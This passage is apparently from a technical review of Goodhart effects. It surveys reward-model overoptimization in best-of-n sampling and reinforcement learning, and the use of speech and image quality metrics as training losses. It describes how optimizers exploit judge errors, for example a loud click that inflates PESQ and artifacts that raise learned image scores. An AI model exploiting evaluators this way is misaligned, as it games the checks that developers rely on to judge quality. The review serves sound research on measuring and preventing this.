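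A judge's errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a developer selects only outputs that score above a threshold and keeps raising it. If the errors are independent of quality and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to that of unselected outputs. If the errors are independent of quality and their tail is light enough, average quality increases without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

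Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the corresponding results for choosing the best of $n$ candidates when quality has a maximum:

| Judge's errors | Quality of the winner as $n$ grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the maximum |
| Laplace (exponentially shrinking tails) | Levels off between the average and the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the average |
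| Normal, but most variable on bad outputs | Can fall below the average |

The last row shows that, besides the tail, it matters which outputs receive the most erratic scores. If the bad ones do, some of them will score extremely high, and with enough candidates one of them will get the top score. In a simulation of this kind, quality still declined even though the judge ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

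El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether overoptimization is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi then dropped the assumption that error and quality are independent. In one of their examples, large errors occur mostly on bad outputs, and quality falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter.

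For problems with checkable answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimated how soon the decline starts. They let the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow two normal distributions, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, selection helps at first and later picks mostly wrong answers. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at about $n^\star$ candidates, where

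$$\ln n^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, $n^\star$ is about 7 when the means differ by 1 and about 3,000 when they differ by 2. Small differences between judges can therefore determine whether the decline starts almost immediately or too late for a developer to ever encounter it.

There is less evidence about which kinds of error real judges make, and most of it comes from reward models, the learned judges that score a language model's answers. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models gave to random text and to a chatbot's answers. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and a search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the researchers measured only the scores.

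Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers, using 32 candidate answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy was highest when choosing between two candidates and 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing from 32. With three others, choosing by score was always less accurate than taking a random answer, and choosing from 32 candidates lowered accuracy by 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these three was a Starling 7B model, and Kwa and colleagues had found a roughly normal distribution of scores for a Starling 7B model on chatbot answers.

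A pool of 32 candidates rarely reveals flaws that appear only among the highest-scoring outputs. If a judge fails on the top 0.1% of its scores, 32 candidates include such an output about 3% of the time, and 1,000 candidates about 63% of the time. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, a pattern that leads to a late decline. Both experiments used text, so their failure rates may not apply to judges of images or speech.

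### Selection among outputs and search beyond them

Choosing the best of $n$ outputs limits how unlikely the winner can be. Selection can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single sample, because the output has to appear among the candidates to be chosen. If a speech generator produces some odd noise once in a million attempts, the best of 100 will be that noise at most once in 10,000 selections.

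Gradient search isn't limited to outputs the system would ordinarily produce. The attack that raised DNSMOS above its score for clean speech took 200 steps and produced waveforms that a speech system would almost never generate by chance. A judge learns from rated examples of ordinary outputs, and its accuracy on those is little evidence of its accuracy on inputs far from them. Training is somewhere in between, because it starts from ordinary outputs, but each update changes what the system produces, and the next update starts from there.

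*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a small mathematical example. A linear model predicts that the outcome improves with the strength of a treatment, but the real outcome at full strength is zero. If the model is wrong only close to full strength, its average error over past data is tiny. But an optimizer chooses full strength, where the prediction is completely wrong. Random assignment in the past data and a separate test sample don't help, because both measure average accuracy, while the optimizer picks a single point.

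Gao and colleagues describe how score and quality could separate when a judge scores text. If longer answers are better throughout the judge's training data, the judge may learn that longer is always better. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the extra length stops improving quality. They considered this kind of failure the main reason for the declines they measured.

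### Measuring how far optimization has gone

To plot quality against optimization pressure, researchers need a measure of pressure. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model's outputs and the original model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

$P_0(x)$ is the probability that the original model produces output $x$, and $P(x)$ is the probability after optimization. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the model now always gives an answer that it used to give once in 100 attempts, the divergence is $\ln100\approx4.6$.

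For the best of $n$, the divergence follows from $n$ alone. Let $u$ be the share of ordinary outputs that the winner outscores. A single random output has a density of 1 at every $u$, while the winner of $n$ has a density of $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues plotted their results against $d$, the square root of the divergence. The simple model with unit variances helps to explain this choice:

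| Candidates | KL divergence | $d$ | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Quality stays between 0.91 and 0.95 times $d$ throughout. If random error were the only problem, a plot of quality against $d$ would be nearly straight, so a downward bend would indicate a different kind of failure.

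### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Collecting enough human ratings to draw such curves would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a model. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and recorded the gold score along the way.

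For the best of $n$, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the judge and the method. $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement in the first formula, and $\beta$ controls the decline. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

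Setting the derivative to zero gives the distance at which quality peaks. With best-of-$n$ sampling, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

The number of candidates at the peak depends strongly on $\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, or about 150 candidates. Halving $\beta$ moves it to $d=4$, or about 24 million candidates. A developer using the judge with the smaller $\beta$ could exhaust the selection budget without seeing a decline.

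Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, and judges trained on more data were also more robust to optimization. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. The size of the language model being optimized made little difference, as quality peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than selection for the same improvement, so a given KL value doesn't represent the same optimization pressure for both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the smaller judge's score rather than against KL, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

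### A gold model is not a person

These experiments show how much optimization against a small judge it takes before a larger "gold" judge disagrees with it, but not when people would disagree. If the small judge has learned a mistake from the gold judge, optimization can exploit that mistake while the gold score keeps rising, so human ratings could peak earlier than the gold score. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real use.

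One of their examples, the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the problem. The best of ten candidates was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and how water damages passing vehicles, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. Scores on single questions are noisy, but averaging over many questions doesn't remove a consistent bias in the gold model.

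Later work has kept using models as the standard of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve, but the measure of quality was GPT-4's comparisons of answers.

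Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to the picture. In their theory, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the judge learns from $M$ comparisons, the divergence may not exceed $K$, and a share $p$ of all possible responses is relevant to a given prompt. The gain in quality is then at most

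$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

This combines two limits. Optimizing against even a perfect judge can't improve quality by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ at divergence $K$ from the original model. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, so they can't identify a response better than the best relevant one among them. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence, which for selection means about ten times as many candidates. Optimizing beyond the divergence that the data justifies is wasted or harmful.

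Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, judges of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. As the amount of data $M$ increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score for the smallest judge closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ ($R^2=0.992$). $\ln M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2=0.990$), while $M$ and $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. The experiment therefore establishes quickly diminishing returns from extra data more firmly than it establishes the exact formula.

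Gui and colleagues give a more general account of the curve's shape. If $q(u)$ is the average quality of outputs that outscore a share $u$ of the others, the winner's expected quality is

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, this average depends more on the top of the range. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. Gui and colleagues proved that $V$ can't have more turning points than $q$, so quality declines with more candidates only if it declines somewhere as the score rises. With a real judge, quality may never peak, although the formula with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ always has a peak.

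The peak can also move without any change in the judge's weights. One reward model scored the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems twice, with and without the question. With the question, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates and showed no statistically clear drop afterwards. Without it, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. Removing the question had also changed the input format, and the drop largely disappeared when the researchers hid the question but kept the format, which suggests that the format change contributed to the drop.

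### Stopping early

Developers can stop optimizing before quality falls. In reinforcement learning, they often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had an effect similar to stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

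With heavy-tailed errors, even a tight limit on divergence from the original model may not help. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ falls as $1/t^3$. If the model is changed to produce an output scoring above 10,000 once in 1,000 attempts, its average score rises by about 10 or more. The divergence is only about 0.02, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two candidates. Almost all of its outputs are the same as before, so quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues proved that such models always exist when the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, but not that training would find them.

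In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for a rule, with a guarantee, for when to stop training. They used small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal, where they could calculate both the true reward and an imperfect substitute. As training on the substitute continued, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

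They explain this geometrically, describing each strategy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible strategies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves in the direction of the substitute reward. As long as the path stays inside the solid and the angle between the substitute and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, which may lower the true reward.

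The stopping rule follows from the same picture. Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the substitute and the true reward, and let $\phi$ be the angle between the next step and the substitute. In the worst case, the step makes an angle of $\theta+\phi$ with the true reward, so it may lower the true reward once this sum exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently once $\cos\phi<\sin\theta$. If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the substitute reward rises at less than half its maximum rate per unit of distance.

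The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It has to prevent a decline for every possible true reward within the angle $\theta$, so it often stops optimization while the actual reward is still rising. A developer using a learned judge would also have to estimate $\theta$ from human ratings, and if the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer applies.

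For selection, checking some outputs directly can show when to stop adding candidates. Gui and colleagues split their questions into two halves and used the correct answers in one half to limit the number of candidates wherever the top scores looked unreliable. On the other half, this raised accuracy for the six bad combinations by 9.2 percentage points over always using 32 candidates. The average gain across all 65 combinations was only 0.85 points, because most of them needed no limit.

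Yano and colleagues tried to decide when to stop without knowing which answers are correct. Their method fits two normal curves to the scores, treats the higher-scoring group as correct, and stops when the formula for $n^\star$ predicts that more candidates will lower accuracy. With a reward model especially prone to this decline, the method improved accuracy on the problems where the decline occurred and saved computation. But it assumes that correct answers score higher on average, so it can't detect a judge that gives wrong answers the higher average score.

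## What happens when a quality metric is used as a training loss?

Training on a metric usually requires a gradient, which shows how slightly changing each of the system's weights would change the score. To get one, developers either rewrite the metric in a differentiable form or train a second network to imitate it and differentiate that network instead.

### Two routes into the loss

Much of the evidence from speech concerns PESQ, a metric that engineers designed by hand. It matches the processed recording to the clean one in loudness and timing, converts both to a representation modelled on human hearing, adds up the differences and maps the total onto the rating scale. POLQA replaced it as the telecommunications standard in 2011, but noise-removal researchers still usually measure quality with PESQ. PESQ is relevant to learned judges because training exploits a metric's errors whether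 they come from a formula or from learned weights. The second route also replaces PESQ with a learned network.

The first route rewrites the metric. A public software package called torch-pesq skips PESQ's time alignment and simplifies its loudness matching, so that a gradient can pass through the remaining steps. Richter, de Oliveira and Gerkmann (2024), in *Investigating Training Objectives for Generative Speech Enhancement*, added this version to the loss of a speech-denoising model:

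$$\mathcal{L}=\|\hat X-X\|_2^2+\alpha\|\hat x-x\|_1-\alpha_P\,\mathrm{PESQ}(\hat x,x)$$

The first term compares the model's spectrogram $\hat X$ with the clean one $X$, and the second compares the waveforms $\hat x$ and $x$. The third subtracts PESQ, so minimizing the loss raises PESQ, and $\alpha_P$ sets the term's weight. At the highest weight tested, the model reached a PESQ of 3.70 on a standard test set, compared with 2.91 without the term. The paper presented the new loss as an improvement in perceptual quality, based on automatic metrics, but also noted that it made the output less faithful to the clean waveform.

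The second route treats the metric as a black box. Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, trained a network called Quality-Net to predict PESQ, froze it, and then trained a denoiser to raise the predicted score. Real PESQ rose within a few updates, and 15 listeners preferred the result to a version trained on squared error. After many more updates, the predicted score kept rising while real PESQ fell, as in the overoptimization curves for reward models. Quality-Net had never been trained on the kind of speech the updated denoiser produced.

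Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *MetricGAN*, fixed this by retraining the imitation throughout. Let $x$ be a noisy recording, $y$ the clean one, $G$ the denoiser and $D$ the imitating network. $Q'$ is real PESQ, rescaled so that 1 is the best score. The imitation minimizes

$$L_D=\mathbb{E}\big[(D(y,y)-1)^2+(D(G(x),y)-Q'(G(x),y))^2\big]$$

and the denoiser minimizes

$$L_G=\mathbb{E}\big[(D(G(x),y)-s)^2\big]$$

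The first term of $L_D$ trains $D$ to give clean speech a score of 1, and the second trains it to predict the real PESQ score of the denoiser's current output. The denoiser then learns to produce output that $D$ scores close to the target $s$, normally 1. Training alternates between the two networks because $D$ is accurate only on outputs similar to those it has recently learned from. This keeps $D$'s scores close to PESQ, but it doesn't reduce the difference between PESQ and listeners' ratings.

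The denoiser in this first test had an average PESQ of 2.13, compared with 2.03 for the same network trained on a simple spectrogram-based loss, and 15 listeners significantly preferred its output. The network had few ways to raise its score without improving the audio. It could only multiply each part of the noisy spectrogram by a number between 0.05 and 1, so it could turn sounds down but couldn't add any. Its output was also still noisy enough that removing more noise was an easy way to raise the score.

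### A model trained on PESQ alone

De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, removed these limits to find out how bad the result could get. They trained a network that could produce any spectrogram, using the differentiable version of PESQ as the only loss, and kept the checkpoint with the highest PESQ on separate validation recordings.

The model's PESQ of 3.82 would have been state of the art. To measure fidelity, the researchers used SI-SDR, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio:

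$$\text{SI-SDR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\|as\|^2}{\|as-\hat s\|^2}$$

Here $s$ is the clean waveform, $\hat s$ the output, and $a$ the volume setting at which $s$ best fits the output. The untreated noisy recordings had an SI-SDR of 8.4 decibels. The PESQ-trained model's output had −19.8 decibels, so the distortion carried about 95 times the energy of the speech. Small timing shifts also lower SI-SDR, so a low value alone doesn't prove that a recording sounds bad. But ten audio experts rated this model's output below the untreated recordings, probably because of its high-pitched artifacts.

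The researchers trained another model to raise PESQ while making SI-SDR as low as possible, and it learned to put a loud click at the start of each recording. They then tested the click alone by setting the first audio sample of each noisy file to 666, when normal samples lie between −1 and 1. This raised PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46 without removing any noise, which would have earned fourth place on a public leaderboard. PESQ matches loudness using a recording's total energy, so the click distorts the match and PESQ greatly underestimates the noise. The click itself is left out of the comparison because PESQ fades each short segment in from zero, which multiplies the first sample by zero.

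With a more robust estimate of loudness, the differentiable version of PESQ became nearly immune to the click and still correlated at 0.973 with real PESQ. But the model trained on PESQ alone had exploited a different flaw, so this fix wouldn't have prevented that.

The differentiable version of PESQ also differs slightly from the real one, and optimization can exploit the difference. When the researchers adjusted six noisy recordings directly for 25,000 steps, the average score rose to 4.40 on the differentiable version but only to 3.76 on real PESQ. For some recordings, real PESQ eventually fell while the loss was still improving.

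### PESQ as one term among several

Developers rarely train on PESQ alone. For example, *Investigating training objective for flow matching-based speech enhancement* (2025) combines perceptual and signal-based losses and reports faster training and better perceptual quality. Results from training on PESQ alone therefore don't settle whether giving it a smaller weight helps. De Oliveira and colleagues tested this in 2026 with two systems, one for each route. They compared versions of the model from Richter and colleagues with PESQ weights of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001, and they trained SEMamba with and without a MetricGAN-style loss.

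They used two test sets. VoiceBank-DEMAND matches the data that the models trained on, while EARS-WHAM has different recordings and is harder. Twelve audio experts sat in a soundproof booth and chose the better-sounding of two recordings, 56 times each, including eight control pairs. The recordings came from 30 samples per test set, all played at the same loudness. The table shows the results for the first system, with the automatic measures taken on the matched set:

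| PESQ weight | PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) | POLQA | COVL | Preference strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.91 | 19.43 | 4.32 | 3.53 | 0.534 |
| 0.0005 | 3.56 | 13.21 | 4.40 | 4.21 | 0.371 |
| 0.001 | 3.73 | 7.70 | 4.22 | 4.33 | 0.095 |

The preference strengths come from a Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into one number per system. If two systems have strengths $p_A$ and $p_B$, listeners should choose A in a fraction $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$ of comparisons. They should therefore prefer the version trained without PESQ to the medium-weight version 59% of the time and to the high-weight version 85% of the time. Doubling the PESQ weight from medium to high raised the PESQ score by 0.17 but made the system much worse by listener preference.

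COVL, a composite score for overall quality that papers often print next to PESQ, rose along with PESQ. COVL is calculated partly from PESQ, so its rise is not independent confirmation. De Oliveira and colleagues calculated that PESQ accounts for 91.1% of the variance in COVL on their data. For two related composites, which rate background noise and speech distortion, the shares were 69.0% and 59.2%. A table that lists PESQ and all three composites therefore mostly repeats the PESQ result.

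The harm depended on the test set. On the matched recordings, listeners hardly distinguished between no PESQ and the medium weight, or between the two versions of SEMamba. On the unfamiliar recordings, the versions without PESQ did about 15 percentage points better than on the matched recordings. Overall, listeners preferred SEMamba without the metric loss ($p=0.030$). This result is weaker than the first system's because the test treats all votes as independent, although they came from only twelve people, and because each version was trained only once, so the difference could be due to luck in training. The first system's steep fall at the high weight is harder to explain by chance.

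### Image metrics with an original to compare

For images, the results depend much more on which metric is used in the loss. Before their main experiment, Ding and colleagues tested 17 full-reference metrics. They started from pure noise or a heavily compressed photograph and changed the pixels to minimize each metric's distance from the original. All the distances fell substantially. With MS-SSIM, DISTS and a few others, the original picture reappeared, but with many of the rest, the final image looked worse than the starting one.

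How a metric behaves as a training loss depends on what information it discards. If two different images produce the same internal description, the metric scores them the same, and an optimizer may end up at either. GMSD, for example, compares edge strength at every pixel but scores only how much the errors vary across the image, so a large error that is the same everywhere gets a perfect score.

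In the main experiment, the researchers trained every network first on mean absolute pixel error (MAE) and then on one of eleven metrics. At least five people judged each of 4,400 pairs of results, with the original shown alongside. The table gives the Bradley–Terry scores for five of the metrics. On this logarithmic scale, a lead of 1 means winning about 73% of comparisons.

| Training metric | Denoising | Deblurring | Enlarging | Compression |
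|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| LPIPS | 0.45 | 3.10 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| DISTS | 0.39 | 3.23 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| FSIM | −0.58 | −1.54 | −0.70 | −0.37 |
| GMSD | −2.04 | −2.75 | −1.85 | −2.06 |

LPIPS and DISTS, both built on features from an image-classification network, gave large improvements in three of the four tasks. In deblurring, LPIPS's lead over MAE corresponds to winning about 95% of comparisons. The four researchers who ran the study had also designed DISTS, but LPIPS came from another group and did nearly as well. FSIM and GMSD made the images worse in all four tasks. MS-SSIM was never significantly better than MAE as a loss, although it predicts the ratings in the traditional databases far better.

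The harmful metrics produced different artifacts. Training on FSIM, GMSD or a third metric that relies on edge strength caused ringing, or false ripples beside edges. Training on VIF exaggerated local contrast, and training on MAD added scattered white dots. Ding and colleagues trace these artifacts to information that each metric ignores, such as local brightness in GMSD.

Denoising was the exception for LPIPS and DISTS. Both tolerate changes in texture, and the networks trained on them sometimes left noise in smooth areas as if it were texture. MAE and MS-SSIM favour smooth results, which suits denoising. A loss can therefore help or hurt depending on whether the errors it misses matter for the task.

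In a more recent success, Ballé, Versari and colleagues (2024) trained an image compression codec on Wasserstein Distortion in *Good, Cheap, and Fast*. This metric uses the same kind of network features as LPIPS, but compares their mean and standard deviation over a small region instead of comparing them position by position, so one patch of grass may replace another. It allows more of this substitution in regions where viewers are less likely to look.

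Human raters saw the original and chose which of two compressed versions resembled it more. The codec trained on Wasserstein Distortion clearly beat versions trained on squared error, MS-SSIM, or a mixture of LPIPS and squared error. Wasserstein Distortion also still correlated with the human scores at above 0.94, higher than LPIPS, DISTS or MS-SSIM, even though some of the systems in the test had been trained on it. The test covered three levels of compression, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier for any metric, but the other metrics had the same advantage.

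This codec fits its weights to each image separately, much as an attacker does, so low optimization pressure can't explain the success. The limit on file size probably helped, because any pattern that improved only the metric's score would have used up bits.

### Image metrics without an original

In *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?*, Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues (2024) trained three networks that enlarge video on a smoothed pixel error. They then continued training with a no-reference quality metric added to the loss, testing seven such metrics in turn.

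Training on most of the metrics improved their scores, by 83% in the case of HyperIQA. Scores on two full-reference metrics, LPIPS and PieAPP, mostly got worse, by up to 111%, so at worst the measured distance from the original more than doubled. Training on MANIQA produced green dotted edges, and training on several other metrics produced coloured dots. Only PaQ-2-PiQ and CLIP-IQA caused no visible patterns, and PaQ-2-PiQ had a hundredth of the weight of the others. PSNR and SSIM hardly changed, so a developer watching only those older formulas would have missed most of the damage. Kashkarov and colleagues judged the artifacts by eye and ran no viewer test.

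A metric's average resistance to attack poorly predicted how it behaved as a loss. MANIQA, NIMA and MDTVSFA all did well in the 15-metric benchmark of attacks, but produced coloured dots when used as losses. For MANIQA and CLIP-IQA, the benchmark's results for repeated gradient steps, which are more like training, were a better predictor.

Adding LPIPS to the loss removed most of the patterns, though NIMA's remained. LPIPS penalizes differences between the enlarged video and the original in a network's features, which discourages dots.

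In *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues (2025) report a gain that people confirmed. They used MUSIQ, another no-reference metric, to train networks that enlarge photographs. Simply adding MUSIQ to the loss covered skies with faint stripes and put alternating red and blue pixels on dark rocks. They removed most of these artifacts with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network's existing weights and trains only small matrices added to them. They also kept the pixel and feature losses that compare the output with a target image.

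Twelve volunteers compared the new system with one trained on images that human annotators had picked, and on average they preferred the new system 69.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 79.1%). This preference can't be attributed to the MUSIQ loss alone, because the new system also used MUSIQ to choose its training images, and no volunteers compared versions with and without the loss. Choosing images with MUSIQ raised the MUSIQ score from 66.4 to 68.1, and adding the loss raised it to 70.8.

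The final score was also higher than 69.6, the score for perfectly copying the highest-scoring available target for each photograph. This suggests that some of the last gain came from the metric overrating the pictures, much like the DNSMOS scores above clean speech in the Real-TSE Challenge. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason. It shows that sharpening a picture with an ordinary filter can raise its scores on learned no-reference metrics, and that oversharpened pictures often score higher despite looking unnatural. People can like moderate sharpening too, so their preference for the new system doesn't rule out that the metric would reward oversharpening.

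### Several speech scores as a reward

A metric can also enter training without any gradient of its own. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, used reinforcement learning on a speech-denoising model that generates audio piece by piece, like a language model. For each noisy recording, the model produces four outputs. Each output gets a reward $R$, and training makes it more or less likely according to

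$$A=\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. The combined reward was the sum of DNSMOS, UTMOS and the share of words that a speech recogniser got right. The researchers also trained versions on each of these measures alone.

In blind comparisons by 21 raters, the version trained with the combined reward beat the original model 71% of the time. The version trained on UTMOS alone was about even with the original, and the one trained on DNSMOS alone won only about a third of the time. These percentages are rough because each of the ten pairings received only about 21 votes on average. For example, the version trained on word accuracy lost to the original 40% to 60% but finished above it in the overall ranking. The DNSMOS version's last place is more certain, since it lost every comparison with two of the other versions.

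Berdoz and colleagues suggest that UTMOS is harder to exploit because it was trained on human ratings. This can't be the whole explanation, because DNSMOS was too. A better one may be that the combined reward limits how much a model can gain by exploiting any one measure. A trick that raises DNSMOS but makes words harder to recognise increases the reward less than a cleaner recording does. Tricks that raise all three measures would still increase the reward, and the experiment didn't take training far enough to show how common they are.

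### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful

Loss weight matters, but the studies don't establish a safe value. Richter and colleagues also tried a PESQ weight of 0.00025, a quarter of their highest. It produced two thirds of the full PESQ gain with a little over a third of the drop in SI-SDR, so the last third of the gain came with most of the drop. No listeners compared this version, so it may be a good compromise or may only do less harm. The value also can't be carried over to other systems, because a weight's effect depends on the size of the other loss terms. The winning Real-TSE system, for example, used a larger weight for DNSMOS than any of these without a visible effect on the score.

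A reference signal helps if it restricts the output. PESQ has access to the clean recording but still allowed a loud click, whereas LPIPS and Wasserstein Distortion kept images close enough to the original for people to like them. Other restrictions, such as MetricGAN's limit on adding sound or the small trainable matrices in the MUSIQ experiment, can partly substitute for a reference signal.

Keeping the original training loss is another such restriction. *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (2025) trained a model to favour outputs that UTMOS rated higher. On recordings with echo, UTMOS rose from 2.03 to 3.18, and NISQA, a judge not used in this training, rose from 2.51 to 2.98. Adding the original loss back slightly reduced the quality gain but preserved the speaker's voice better.

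*QualiTeacher* (2026) proposes a consistency check for no-reference metrics, which have no original image to compare against. One score comes from restoring the whole damaged image and then cropping it, and the other from cropping the same region first and then restoring it. The loss penalizes any difference between the two scores, because an artifact that wrongly raises the score in one case will often not do so in the other. The check misses artifacts that raise both scores equally.

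The match between training and test data matters most when the loss contains a learned imitation of the metric. SEMamba's metric loss, which is meant to raise PESQ, raised it from 3.35 to 3.42 on the matched recordings but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on the unfamiliar ones. The imitation was trained only on the matched collection. On the unfamiliar recordings, it predicted an average PESQ of 1.75 when the real value was 2.16, a much larger error than on the matched ones.

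Close, Hain and Goetze (2022), in *MetricGAN+/-*, had already identified the narrow range of scores in the training data as a weakness of such imitations. To widen that range, they added a network that produces speech with other scores. PESQ rose from 3.05 to 3.22, and the denoiser also handled unfamiliar noise and voices better. This makes the imitation a better guide to PESQ, but de Oliveira and colleagues' first system used PESQ's own formula instead of an imitation, and listeners still liked it less on unfamiliar recordings.

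## What happened when the Fréchet distance became a training loss?

The Fréchet distance scores a whole set of images at once, unlike PESQ and LPIPS. It has been the standard measure of progress in image generation since 2017, but hardly anyone trained models on it directly until 2026.

Using the Fréchet distance as a training loss also made an unusually clean experiment possible. Researchers can compute the distance with features from many networks, so they can train a generator on one version and test it on the others.

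### From two sets of images to one number

To compute the distance, researchers run every image through a network that learned some other task, and keep the list of numbers (features) that one of its last layers produces. Inception, an image classifier, gives 2,048 features per image. Each set of images is then reduced to the mean of its features, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

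$$\mathrm{FD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula shrinks to

$$\mathrm{FD}=(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

Suppose the feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images, and a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1 in generated ones. The distance is $1^2+1^2=2$. Suppose a second generator gives a value of 8 in half its images and 12 in the other half. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 2, so the distance is zero, even if most real images have values near 10, which this generator never produces.

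The distance can therefore miss a flaw that doesn't change the network's features, or one that changes the features but not their means and covariances.

### Why it stayed an evaluation measure

Every term in the Fréchet distance has a gradient, so a model can in principle be trained on it, but a training batch contains too few images to estimate the covariance well. The covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Evaluations usually estimate these from 50,000 generated images, whereas a batch has perhaps 1,024. With so few, the estimated covariance shows no variation in at least half of the 2,048 independent directions in feature space.

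In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of the error for normally distributed features. With $d$ features and $n$ images, the usual estimate can be off by an amount proportional to $d^2/n$, and averaging repeated estimates doesn't remove this error. By that formula, the error is about 49 times as large for a batch of 1,024 images as for 50,000. Computing gradients through 50,000 images at every step would avoid the problem, but it would take too much computation.

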